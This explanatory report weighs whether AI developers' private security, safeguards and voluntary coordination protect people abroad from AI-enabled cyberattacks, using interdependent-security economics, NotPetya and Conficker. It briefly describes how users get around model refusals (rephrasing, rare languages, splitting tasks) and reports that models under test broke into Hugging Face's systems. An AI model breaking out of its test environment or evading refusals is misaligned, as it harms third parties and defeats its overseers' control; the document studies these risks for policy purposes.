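# Whether AI companies' own security measures are enough against cyber threats that cross borders

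## What AI developers can secure and how cyber harm crosses borders

AI developers are companies that train advanced AI models. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. These models write software well, and the same skill lets them find weaknesses in software and write code that attacks it, so they help both people who defend computer networks and people who break into them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers respond by securing their own systems, limiting what their models will do and choosing who may use the strongest ones. Most of these companies are in the United States or China, but attackers and victims can be anywhere. The dispute is over whether such private measures, with some cooperation among the companies, can protect people in countries that have no say in how developers operate.

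### What a developer can secure

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer knowing. Keeping the file secret is the part of the developer's job closest to ordinary corporate security. OpenAI's action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the usual tools: tighter access controls, separation between sensitive parts of the network, closer monitoring, checks on hardware and software suppliers, and precautions against insider threats.

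Securing a model's weights against theft protects the developer's investment and its customers and, less directly, strangers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many of the limits on what a model will do are in its weights. A thief could therefore remove those limits and pass on an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

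How well a developer's security would hold depends on the attacker. Researchers at the RAND Corporation mapped 38 ways of attacking model weights and defined five security levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops organised cybercriminals and disloyal insiders, and level 5 is meant to withstand a state that makes the company a priority target. Best practice at frontier developers does not reach level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3, but noted that none of them publishes its level. Anthropic has been fairly open about the limits of its protection. AI Lab Watch, a blog on AI companies' safety plans, quotes an Anthropic security standard that aims to stop most attackers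 but excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company.

Even perfect secrecy would not protect the victims of an attacker who pays to use the model through the ordinary service. Against this kind of misuse, developers rely on safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use or behaviour of a model. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (automated detectors that look for signs of abuse), and review activity afterwards to close the accounts of people they catch. Because these safeguards act on the attacker, they help protect targets in any country, including a hospital that has never heard of the developer.

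Safeguards still fail often enough to matter, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users who get around a refusal by rephrasing the request, writing in a language that is rare in the training data, or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and asking for each in a separate conversation. In February 2026, it reported that such attacks were succeeding less often than before but still at a relatively high rate. Safeguards are also difficult to apply in cybersecurity because a request to find the weak point in a program can look the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from someone who wants to break into it. A developer that refuses both requests also denies help to the maintainer.

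Developers can partly address that problem by controlling who has access instead of judging each request. In a restricted release, the developer gives a model only to vetted users, usually so that defenders have it first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave its Claude Mythos model to a select group of industry partners, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has tiers, and customers who want a more powerful or more permissive model must accept stricter vetting and monitoring.

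Restricting access disadvantages defenders who are not on the list. OpenAI concedes in its plan that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not operate such models even if they had them. It intends to reach them through security vendors and programmes supported by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It also promises democratic allies and partners wider access "over time". A water utility without access has to wait for someone else to find and fix the flaws in its software. Unauthorised users may also get around the list. Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that Anthropic was investigating claims that such users had reached Mythos in the same month as the Glasswing launch.

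Companies can also do some of this through voluntary coordination, which means joint action that no law requires, such as sharing information about threats. OpenAI wants developers to exchange signs of abuse through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It argues that an attacker may be using several companies' models at once, so no single company sees the whole operation.

### From a flaw to a patch

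A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. It does no damage until somebody finds it and builds an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to attack a system. The software's maker removes the flaw by issuing a patch, a change to the code that protects only those who install it. Careful researchers practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately so that a patch can be ready before the flaw becomes public.

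Once a patch is published, attackers can use it to find the flaw and exploit it on machines whose owners have not yet updated them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that groups with links to states already use AI to analyse disclosed vulnerabilities. Many owners are slow to update because the update might break something else, the machine is too old to receive one, or nobody on the staff is responsible for it.

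Cyber harm crosses borders because banks, ministries and factories all over the world run the same few operating systems, and programmers everywhere build their products from the same free libraries of code. A flaw in a popular library is therefore a flaw in every product that contains it, and sometimes the product's owner doesn't know the library is there. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that the defender and the target are often different organisations: one company writes the software and the patches, another may supply the antivirus program, and the organisation under attack may be too small to afford skilled defenders.

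The NotPetya attack, which did not involve AI, is the standard example of how far the damage from a cyberattack can spread. Russian military intelligence wanted to cripple Ukrainian infrastructure, and on 27 June 2017 it released malware through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting. The malware looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them, but Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) explains that its makers designed it so that paying would not restore the files.

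About 80% of the systems affected by NotPetya were in Ukraine, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in an online guide to international cyber law. The malware also reached some of the world's largest companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists the losses these companies reported. The Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs and lost about $300 million. FedEx lost $400 million, mainly through a European delivery business it owned, and the drug maker Merck lost about $670 million. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) gives an estimate of $10 billion for the total damage.

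Microsoft had issued a patch for the main flaw before the attack, but NotPetya could still get into patched computers by entering an unpatched one and using the passwords it found in memory. Economists call this interdependent security: each party's risk depends on the precautions that others take. The damage also spread to firms whose computers were never infected. By a conservative estimate from Crosignani and colleagues, customers of the infected companies lost $7.3 billion, four times what those companies reported losing, because goods and services they relied on did not arrive. Such a loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Externalities are the starting point for economic models in which companies spend too little on security.

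Crosignani and colleagues write that the US National Security Agency had built the exploit and that a hacking group had leaked it to the public two months earlier. This is relevant to AI developers because an agency with far more security expertise than most companies had failed to keep a dangerous capability to itself, and the leak ended up harming others, including a Danish shipping line and its customers.

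### How harm travels from a developer to people abroad

The most familiar route is misuse, in which a customer, or someone with a stolen account, uses a model to attack a target in another country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case, reported by one developer in November 2025, in which an attacker used the developer's models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. The developer, the attacker and the victim may be in three different countries. Lohn observes that cybercriminals often live where the authorities shield them from their foreign victims. In such cases, a refusal by the model or an account ban may be the only thing that stops the attack in time.

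Someone can also take the capability from the developer, for example by stealing the model's weights or by distillation, which is cheaper and needs no break-in. In distillation, the copier sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that the White House was accusing mostly China-based groups of this. In September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The agencies described requests spread over many accounts and platforms, and proxies that hid where the users were, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is also a routine research technique, but object to the scale and purpose of its use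 here.

Either way, the original developer's safeguards no longer apply. The new owner decides what the copy will refuse and who may use it. If the owner releases it as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, nobody can recall it.

Harm can also start in the developer's own testing, without a customer misusing a model or a thief stealing one. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, as Hiscott and Hendrycks recount in *AISN #78* (2026). Preventing this kind of accident depends on how well the developer isolates its test environment, how closely it monitors the models there, and whether training has made them likely to stay within bounds, rather than on vetting customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the same protections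 and describes how the company tightened them after the break-in.

The last route can start with defensive work. AI systems are now very good at finding flaws. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, and systems in the contest also found others that nobody had planted. Repair is slower because a maintainer has to check each report, then write and test a patch, which thousands of organisations then have to install. If a developer and its partners disclose flaws faster than maintainers can patch them and organisations can install the patches, those organisations face more public, unrepaired weaknesses than before. Withholding the flaws is also risky, since someone who would exploit them may find them with another model.

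### What "sufficient" can mean

People who disagree about whether developers' measures are sufficient are often applying different tests. The narrowest, which could be called the own-safety standard, requires that the developer's own systems and customers are safe, meaning that nobody steals the model weights, customers' data stays private and the service keeps running. This is roughly what a company's board or insurer would want to know. A developer could fully meet this standard while one of its users was using its model to steal from bank accounts on another continent.

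A more demanding test is the no-added-harm standard, under which the developer must not make outsiders worse off. Outsiders include victims of misuse and accidents, and people exposed by a badly handled disclosure. The standard is difficult to apply because it requires a baseline for judging whether someone is worse off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a version of this comparison called marginal risk, the amount by which releasing a model adds to the danger from existing models and tools. If a rival already sells something equally capable, a careless release adds little danger and may meet the standard. But the report also warns that small additions, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large total over successive releases. Restricted release is also hard to judge. A foreign utility that never receives the model is no worse off than before, unless discoveries by the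 partners that do receive it lead attackers to a flaw the utility cannot patch.

Under the total-exposure standard, potential victims' total exposure to AI-enabled attack must stay tolerable whatever other developers do. A hospital whose records are locked suffers the same harm if the attacker used another company's model. Restraint by one developer therefore cannot meet this standard, although a developer can help by getting software repaired. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly argues that no single country, company or institution can deal adequately with AI's security problems. What counts as tolerable is a judgement, and a clinic with ten-year-old computers will reach its limit well before a large bank does.

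Much of the disagreement comes from people using different standards without saying so. In its April plan, OpenAI predicts that AI with strong cyber skills will almost certainly become available around the world. People who apply the no-added-harm standard can treat this forecast as a partial defence of developers, since the capability would have arrived without them, while those who apply the total-exposure standard will treat it as proof that no developer's own precautions can be enough. The rest of the disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly rivals catch up and how many organisations abroad install patches in time.

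## The case that securing each company separately leaves others exposed

Economists who doubt that companies will buy enough security on their own assume that a company weighs the cost of a precaution only against the losses it would suffer itself. Even a careful company making sensible business decisions can therefore leave other people badly protected.

### A model of two firms

The standard model comes from *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002), whose main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from another airline's flight, so a bomb that one airline misses can explode on another's plane. Kunreuther and Heal argued that computer networks are similar, because a hacker who gets into one machine can often reach the rest.

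In a simple model, two identical firms, A and B, must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to buy a precaution that costs c. Without it, a firm suffers a direct breach with probability p. The precaution removes that risk, but a breach can still spread from the other firm, with probability q, if that firm is unprotected. Either kind of breach costs the firm L, and a second breach does no further damage.

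Suppose a breach causes a loss (L) of 100, an unprotected firm has a 0.1 chance (p) of being breached directly, and an unprotected neighbour gives any firm a 0.2 chance (q) of being breached through it. An unprotected firm then expects to lose 10 from direct breaches (0.1 × 100), and any firm with an unprotected neighbour expects to lose 20 from that neighbour (0.2 × 100). If neither firm buys the precaution, each expects to lose 28 rather than 30, because a firm can suffer the loss only once and one time in ten a direct breach has already caused it.

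| | B buys the precaution | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys the precaution** | A loses c, B loses c | A loses c + 20, B loses 10 |
| **A does not** | A loses 10, B loses c + 20 | A loses 28, B loses 28 |

If B is protected, the precaution saves A 10, so A buys it at any price below 10. If B is unprotected, the precaution saves A only 8, because one time in five a breach from B would have caused the loss anyway. The price thresholds are pL in the first case and pL(1−q) in the second.

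When c is below 8, both firms buy the precaution because it pays for itself whatever the neighbour does. Between 8 and 10, each firm buys only if it expects the other to buy. Both firms buying and neither buying are both stable outcomes, and the firms may remain unprotected because neither is assured that the other will buy. Above 10, neither firm buys, even though both would gain if both bought at any price up to 28, which is pL + (1−p)qL. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. At a price of 15, for example, each firm would lose 15 instead of 28 if both bought, but each could cut its own loss to 10 by leaving the precaution to the other.

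Under Kunreuther and Heal's definitions, q cannot exceed p on a computer network, because a machine has to catch a virus before it can pass it on. This limit narrows the ranges but does not remove them. With q at 0.05, the thresholds of 8, 10 and 28 become 9.5, 10 and 14.5.

The problem is also worse for networks than for airlines because a virus, unlike a bomb that explodes only once, can copy itself to every machine it reaches, so each additional unprotected neighbour adds to the danger. With q still at 0.05, the precaution is worth 9.5 to a firm with one unprotected neighbour, 6.3 to a firm with nine, and about 0.06 to a firm with 99, for which it hardly matters. Carnegie Endowment (2019) makes the related point that anyone who uses other companies' software, or simply the internet, takes on some risk that no amount of care can remove.

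### Losses outside the industry

In the cases so far, every victim has also been a firm that could buy precautions. Kunreuther and Heal mention that other people may suffer too, as when a collapsing building disrupts nearby businesses, and they treat such losses as a further reason for regulation.

Now suppose a direct breach also costs people abroad 200, leaving the neighbouring firm aside for the moment. The precaution removes a one-in-ten chance of that loss, so it is worth 20 to them. It is also worth 10 to the firm, which makes 30 in total. At a price of 25, the firm would turn it down even though the total benefit exceeds the price.

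Cooperation between companies closes only part of this gap. If the firm and its neighbour sign a binding agreement, they will buy any precaution that costs less than 28 each, which solves their prisoner's dilemma. But each unprotected firm also costs people abroad 20 on average, so for the world the precaution is worth buying at any price up to 48 per firm. If the price is between 28 and 48, the two firms will agree to do without it, even if they cooperate perfectly, because their agreement ignores harm to anyone but themselves. Voluntary coordination among AI developers could likewise work exactly as its members intend and still do too little to protect a hospital in another country.

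Some precautions also shift danger onto others. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a thief who picks one of ten houses at random. If one household puts up a sign saying it has a burglar alarm, the thief chooses among the other nine, and their risk rises from 10% to about 11%. One benefit is that the neighbours now have more reason to buy alarms of their own. A developer that closes a criminal's account may similarly send him to a rival's model.

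### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

How much one careful company can achieve depends on how the efforts of different parties combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Varian followed earlier work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer in distinguishing three cases, which he illustrated with city walls. Security depends on total effort if a wall's strength depends on all the work that goes into it, on the weakest link if attackers climb over at the lowest point, and on the best shot if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

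Varian then asked what happens when each party considers only its own costs and benefits. In the total-effort case, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work while the others free-ride. That party always does too little, because it ignores what the others gain. As the group grows, the ideal amount of effort rises but the actual amount stays the same. The best-shot case has the same outcome. In the weakest-link case, nobody benefits from doing more than the least careful party, so the party with the least to gain sets the level for everyone.

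All three patterns occur in AI security. Withholding a dangerous capability is a weakest-link problem. If five developers withhold from the public models that are good at hacking, but a sixth publishes the weights of an equally capable model, attackers can use that one.

Finding a flaw is closer to Varian's best-shot case, in which security depends on the greatest single effort. The developer with the best model needs to find the flaw only once, and reporting it to the software's maker can then benefit users everywhere, including in countries where no company trains frontier models. But by Varian's reasoning, the developer will still search less than it would if it counted those users' gains as its own.

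Patching depends on every organisation, because each one that installs a patch reduces the number of machines an attacker can exploit, and no developer can install it for them all. Within one organisation's network, patching can become a weakest-link problem again, as it did with NotPetya.

One of Varian's results counts against the pessimistic view. When the parties in a weakest-link problem are identical, the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is also the best for the group, whatever its size, because each party's share of the costs equals its share of the benefits. When the parties differ, the one with the highest costs or the least to gain sets the level of security for the whole group, and a larger group is likely to include a party with even higher costs or less to gain.

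AI developers do differ in this respect. A company that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to guard the weights, while one that gives its weights away to attract users does not. Even the favourable result covers only the parties making the choice. If developers all settle on the level of care that suits them best, it may still be too low for people abroad who bear losses but have no say.

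### What a border adds

Economists usually suggest fines, legal liability or regulation for problems of this kind. In the two-firm example with c at 15, a fine of just over 7 for going without the precaution would make both firms buy it, whatever each expected the other to do. All three remedies need an authority with power over everyone whose precautions matter.

If the firms are in different countries and only A's government imposes the fine, A buys the precaution for 15 but still expects to lose 20 because B is unprotected, so its total loss rises from 28 to 35. B does nothing, and its loss falls from 28 to 10. Their combined loss falls from 56 to 45, but the government that acted has made its own firm worse off, so each government has a reason to wait for the other.

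People abroad also have fewer ways to put pressure on a developer. A company loses money when its customers leave, and a government worries about voters who have lost their savings or had an operation cancelled. A foreign clinic attacked with an American or Chinese model is neither a customer of the developer nor a voter in its country. If the clinic sues, it will probably have to show which model the attacker used and that better safeguards would have prevented the attack. It may have to do this in a foreign court, with evidence held by the developer or by police in a third country.

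Kunreuther and Heal use the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 to illustrate how hard it can be to prove a cause. The bomb was in a bag checked in at Malta. The bag travelled through Frankfurt to London Heathrow, where it went onto the flight, and neither airport inspected it. Investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag had caused the explosion and where it had come from. An attacker who runs a copied model on his own machines may leave much less evidence.

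Developers in different countries have no common court to set a standard of care. This matters particularly for weakest-link problems, where security depends on the least careful party. Varian shows that making the careless party pay for all the damage is generally not enough to solve these problems, but a negligence rule works. Under that rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and only those who fall below it have to pay. Everyone then also knows what level of care to expect from the others.

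Regulators may not know how large cyber losses are. Kopp, Kaffenberger and Wilson (2017), in *Cyber Risk, Market Failures, and Financial Stability*, point out that governments have strategic reasons to hide both their losses and their defences from one another. A developer that wanted to reduce the harm its models do abroad would therefore have incomplete information.

### Shared technology and faster attacks

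Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI most directly in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a June note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system for its member governments. The note gives the writers' own views, not IMF policy. They worry less about new kinds of attack than about the speed and breadth of familiar ones. When a model finds a flaw in software or cloud services that banks in many countries share, attackers may be able to use it against many institutions almost at once, before any of them has fixed it. Failures that would once have been isolated then happen together, and they can spread further if customers and trading partners lose confidence.

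Evidence supports several links in this chain. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to others in 2025, 65% less than a year before. They also write that in Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Mythos found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

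According to Adrian and colleagues, banks in poorer countries depend on the same global software as banks in rich countries, but have fewer specialists and less access to the best defensive models. They also buy more of their financial software from small suppliers, who take longer to patch it. This is partly offset by AI being less effective against such custom-built programs than against widely used ones. Adrian and colleagues consider developers' voluntary policies useful, but say they cannot replace internationally coordinated oversight where financial stability is at stake.

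Their claim about incentives has less support. They write that companies' incentives to deal with cyber risk may differ from what would be best for society, and that public intervention is therefore necessary. They cite two older papers for this. One, by Kopp and colleagues, draws on Kunreuther and Heal's model and argues that companies can free-ride on each other's security.

The other, Kashyap and Wetherilt's *Some Principles for Regulating Cyber Risk*, gives four reasons why private and public interests differ. A firm has little reason to care how its failure would affect confidence in other firms. The price of popular software does not reflect the danger of having so many companies use the same product. Firms plan to call in outside experts after an attack, but there will not be enough experts if many firms are hit at once. And a firm that has suffered a breach may keep quiet to protect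 its reputation, even though others could learn from it. These reasons are plausible, and the shortage of experts would be worse in the simultaneous attacks that Adrian and colleagues fear. But Kashyap and Wetherilt say they derived them from standard economic theory, and neither they nor Adrian and colleagues measured how far companies' spending falls short.

### Planning for failure

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies similar reasoning to developers' policies for handling dangerous models. These policies describe tests, the results that would trigger stronger protection, and the conditions under which a company would hold a model back. Almost all of this is prevention. Mengesha finds little about what developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would do together if prevention failed, so they might be discussing it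 for the first time during a crisis.

He attributes this to incentives. Preparation benefits many people a little, but its costs fall on the company that delays a product or pays staff to stand by. A company may also prefer to stay vague about what would make it act, which leaves it more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. When companies do publish conditions, these can permit weaker safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is to be expected in a weakest-link problem, where a company gains little by being more careful than the least careful party.

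Mengesha also cites experiments in which players could pay into a common fund to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much was needed, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI developers do not know where the dangerous thresholds are either, or how their rivals would respond if they reached one.

His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of possible emergencies, chosen by an independent panel with changing membership. Developers and the other organisations involved would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A developer might have to say, for example, whom it would warn and whose access it would suspend if criminals used its model against hospitals in several countries. The authority would compare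 the plans to find gaps, such as two organisations each relying on the other to send the warning.

Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. They might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. These incentives are meant to address the problem that companies can make promises without giving anything up. A smaller version would need only scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans.

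Mengesha does not expect a global registry, because states and companies distrust each other too much. He suggests starting within one country, between two friendly governments or in a single industry, with procedures that others could join later. He also warns that companies might file impressive plans that they could not or would not carry out, that the authority might mistake paperwork for readiness, and that companies might steer the choice of scenarios away from awkward ones.

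The plans might also be open only to the participants and the authority, for understandable security reasons. A hospital in a country outside the arrangement would then depend on someone inside the arrangement remembering to include foreign hospitals in the plan.

### What has been measured

The best evidence that a company's cyber losses spread to others is still Crosignani and colleagues' estimate of what NotPetya cost the infected companies' customers. The estimate covers only part of the harm, because they traced the effects from eight large listed companies and left out directly infected firms in Ukraine and Russia as well as hospitals and government agencies, for which they lacked data. But they found no significant effect on the infected companies' suppliers or on the affected customers' own customers.

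Kunreuther and Heal cite a study by Ayres and Levitt of Lojack, a hidden device that helps police recover stolen cars. Because thieves cannot tell which cars have it, it protects all cars a little. In high-crime areas, an additional device brought society benefits of up to 15 times its cost, but the owner who paid for it received less than 10% of the total benefit. The theory predicts this kind of gap between private and public gain, though nobody has produced a comparable figure for AI developers' safeguards.

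A large spillover does not by itself prove that companies spend too little, since preventing some losses would cost more than the losses themselves. Romanosky (2019), in *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?*, argues that people too readily treat each breach as evidence of neglect. Perfect security would be wasteful, so even a company that spent the right amount would sometimes suffer a breach. He complains that researchers have hardly tested whether companies already invest about the right amount, and cites research that put firms' losses from cyber incidents at less than 1% of revenue.

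That figure could mean that the problem is small, or that most of the harm falls on somebody else. Romanosky was writing mainly about leaks of American consumers' data, and he cites surveys suggesting that most victims lose no money. Those surveys are a poor guide to attacks that stop a hospital or a port from working, but his objection still applies to the argument about AI. Nobody has published figures for the cost of developers' precautions or the probabilities of direct and spreading breaches, so it is unclear which range of the two-firm model developers are in. If the precautions are cheap enough, companies will buy them without outside pressure.

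Attacks also differ in how strongly they spread. WannaCry, another piece of malware from 2017, affected more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, but Kashyap and Wetherilt observe that it did not affect firms that had installed the latest Windows patches. A firm could protect its own machines from WannaCry whatever other firms did, which was not true of NotPetya.

In the example with a loss of 200 abroad, the victims also cannot pay the firm to be more careful, sue it or stop doing business with it, but some real outsiders can. Crosignani and colleagues found that after NotPetya, affected customers were more likely to end their relationships with the infected suppliers and find new ones. The infected companies' share prices fell by about 5% when they disclosed the damage. A company that expects to lose customers and market value in this way has a reason to protect its customers, including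 foreign ones.

Large customers can also set security requirements in advance. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse transfers from airlines that did not. Their later paper *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) identifies conditions under which precautions by some firms lead the rest to follow. A few big banks or cloud companies might start such a shift by refusing to buy from AI developers with poor security.

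All of these pressures come from people who already do business with the company. Crosignani and colleagues found that the losses from NotPetya were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers, who are also the least able to leave. A water utility attacked with a model can't press the developer by cancelling a contract if it was never a customer. The argument is therefore strongest for victims who have no dealings with the developer, and weaker for its large customers, whatever country they are in.

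Even if companies spend too little on security, a government would not necessarily do better. In the two-firm example, the government knows the right fine and has no interests of its own, but real regulators lack the knowledge to set precise rules. Romanosky argues that requirements set in advance work well when the regulator knows which precautions prevent harm, and that the security field has not established this. Kopp and colleagues, who favour regulation, also accept that the best policy is unclear. If a government made every developer adopt an ineffective precaution, it would raise their costs without making people abroad any safer.

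## The case that private safeguards and voluntary coordination can suffice

If regulators lack the knowledge to write good rules, the companies that run the models may be better placed to act. They see misuse as it happens, and the largest lose a great deal when people stop trusting their products. On this view, developers' own safeguards and voluntary cooperation can protect people abroad at least as well as governments would.

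### Why companies might do enough

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests as they arrive. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that when a request looks like part of an attack, the company may block the answer, pass the request to a less capable model, or have software and staff review the account. The company needs no warrant for this and doesn't have to know which country the attacker is in. Police often hear of an attack only afterwards, but a company can act while the attacker is still at work, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it disrupted an espionage campaign.

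Companies can also change their rules faster than a parliament can pass a law. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of practice hacking exercises called capture-the-flag challenges. By November, a newer OpenAI model scored 76%. A law based on what models could do in August would have been out of date before it came to a vote. OpenAI concedes that no safeguard can stop all misuse without badly hampering defenders. Supporters of private measures can accept this, because a government inspector would face the same trade-off and know less about the model.

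The economic argument for this view depends on companies being unequal. In the two-firm model, the firms were identical and neither would pay for a benefit that went mostly to others. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups often avoid this problem because one or two members have enough at stake to pay for everyone. Suppose a security measure costs 30 and is worth 100 to ten companies together. If they are all the same size, each gains 10 and none will buy it alone. If one of them gains 40, it will buy the measure, and the other nine will get the protection free. Varian's point that the big company will still do too little for the group applies here too. But if someone searches hard enough to find a flaw in a hospital's software, it doesn't matter to the hospital that they ignored its interests.

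Research on self-government also offers some support for voluntary coordination. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry, King and Lenox mention numerous cases in which people who shared a fishery or a forest successfully regulated its use among themselves. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI developers, because a fisherman who takes too much reduces his own future catch, whereas most of the people harmed abroad by a misused model have no connection to the company that made it.

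*Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026), a column for the news site Semafor, opposes leaving AI safety to states. It quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on technology in US-China relations, as saying that "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders". *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that in the same month a California security company showed how an attacker could break into the Chinese app WeChat, and that WeChat's owner, Tencent, dealt with the risk.

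Two companies can report software flaws to each other even while their governments accuse each other of spying, because a software maker wants its product to be safe no matter who finds the flaw. Governments find this harder because their intelligence agencies collect flaws to use against one another, so each has reason to wonder what the other left out of a warning.

Sacks's remark still leaves open whether companies' own safeguards are enough. It implies that no single government can cover the problem, but a company's reach is also limited, usually to the machines it runs.

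### Conficker

The Conficker worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, tested how far private cooperation can reach when it appeared in November 2008. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched about four weeks earlier. In January 2009, the security company Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch. Millions of people with counterfeit copies of Windows could not get it.

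The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, explains how Conficker's author could send new instructions to the botnet of infected machines. Each day, every machine calculated the same list of 250 random-looking internet addresses and tried to contact them. The author could calculate the list too, register one of the addresses in advance and put new code there. But researchers took the worm apart and learned to produce the same list. If they could register or block every address first, the author would be unable to reach the machines.

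The organisers needed help from the registries, the organisations that control address endings such as .com and .cn. In late January 2009, Microsoft approached Neustar, which ran .biz, and Neustar asked ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, to waive its usual fees. ICANN agreed, though it had never had such a request. Three companies, including Neustar, ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, so the organisers could cover much of the list by dealing with only those three. The organisers worried about China, but the Chinese authorities agreed to block the .cn addresses soon after a public holiday ended. By 12 February, when the Conficker Working Group announced itself, it had registered every address for the next ten days.

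The author then released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, under 116 endings. The group had less than three weeks to organise blocking with registries in more than 100 countries. Some registries wanted court orders before taking an address from its owner, a few said their national rules forbade what the group asked, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority cooperated anyway. Governments could hardly have negotiated a treaty in that time.

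The blocking was good but not perfect. In March the group mistakenly left two of the addresses unregistered, and infected machines used them to fetch the new version. Nearly a million machines upgraded despite the group's work. Even so, almost everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the effort had kept the author from taking control of the botnet. The 15 interviewees were members of the blocking group judging their own work, and nobody knew what the author had planned, so it is hard to say how much damage they prevented.

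However, the members thought they had failed most at cleaning infected computers. Millions of machines still carried the early versions when the study was written in 2010. The group's chairman, Rodney Joffe, said, "The operation was a complete success, but the patient died", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*.

A few hundred specialists could block the addresses. Most of the companies involved registered them for free, and legitimate websites that occasionally went down by mistake were soon back. Cleaning the infected computers was harder because it needed action from millions of owners, including all those who had not installed the patch. Microsoft released a removal tool in January 2009, but it could not reach people who did not update their computers. Some members doubted that a complete clean-up had ever been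 realistic.

Much like the registries that cut off Conficker's author, an AI developer can cut off an attacker who uses its service, but it can't repair the computers of the attacker's next target.

The success against Conficker was not purely private, because the plan would have had a large gap without the organisation that ran .cn, which had strong ties to the Chinese government. Police forces from several countries followed the group's mailing lists but were unable or unwilling to contribute formally. Sharing data was harder than blocking addresses. China kept its own records of infected machines, and attempts to exchange data with the United States caused friction.

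The arrangement was also fragile, because many members had other jobs and worked on Conficker at night and on weekends. An earlier campaign against the Srizbi botnet had lapsed because of the cost. Members later recommended that future groups hire two or three permanent staff and set up an official channel for alerting the US government, instead of relying on personal contacts.

### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

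The usual example of lasting self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. INPO evaluates its members' plants and tells them what to improve. Operators have good reasons to care about one another's standards. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and the US Price-Anderson Act requires them all to contribute to compensation if an accident costs more than the responsible plant's insurance covers.

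INPO cannot close a plant, but it can report one to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US government's safety regulator, which can. King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. After that, operators knew that ignoring INPO could lead to a federal inspection or a shutdown. It is harder to say how much of the industry's later safety record is due to INPO, because the commission also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island.

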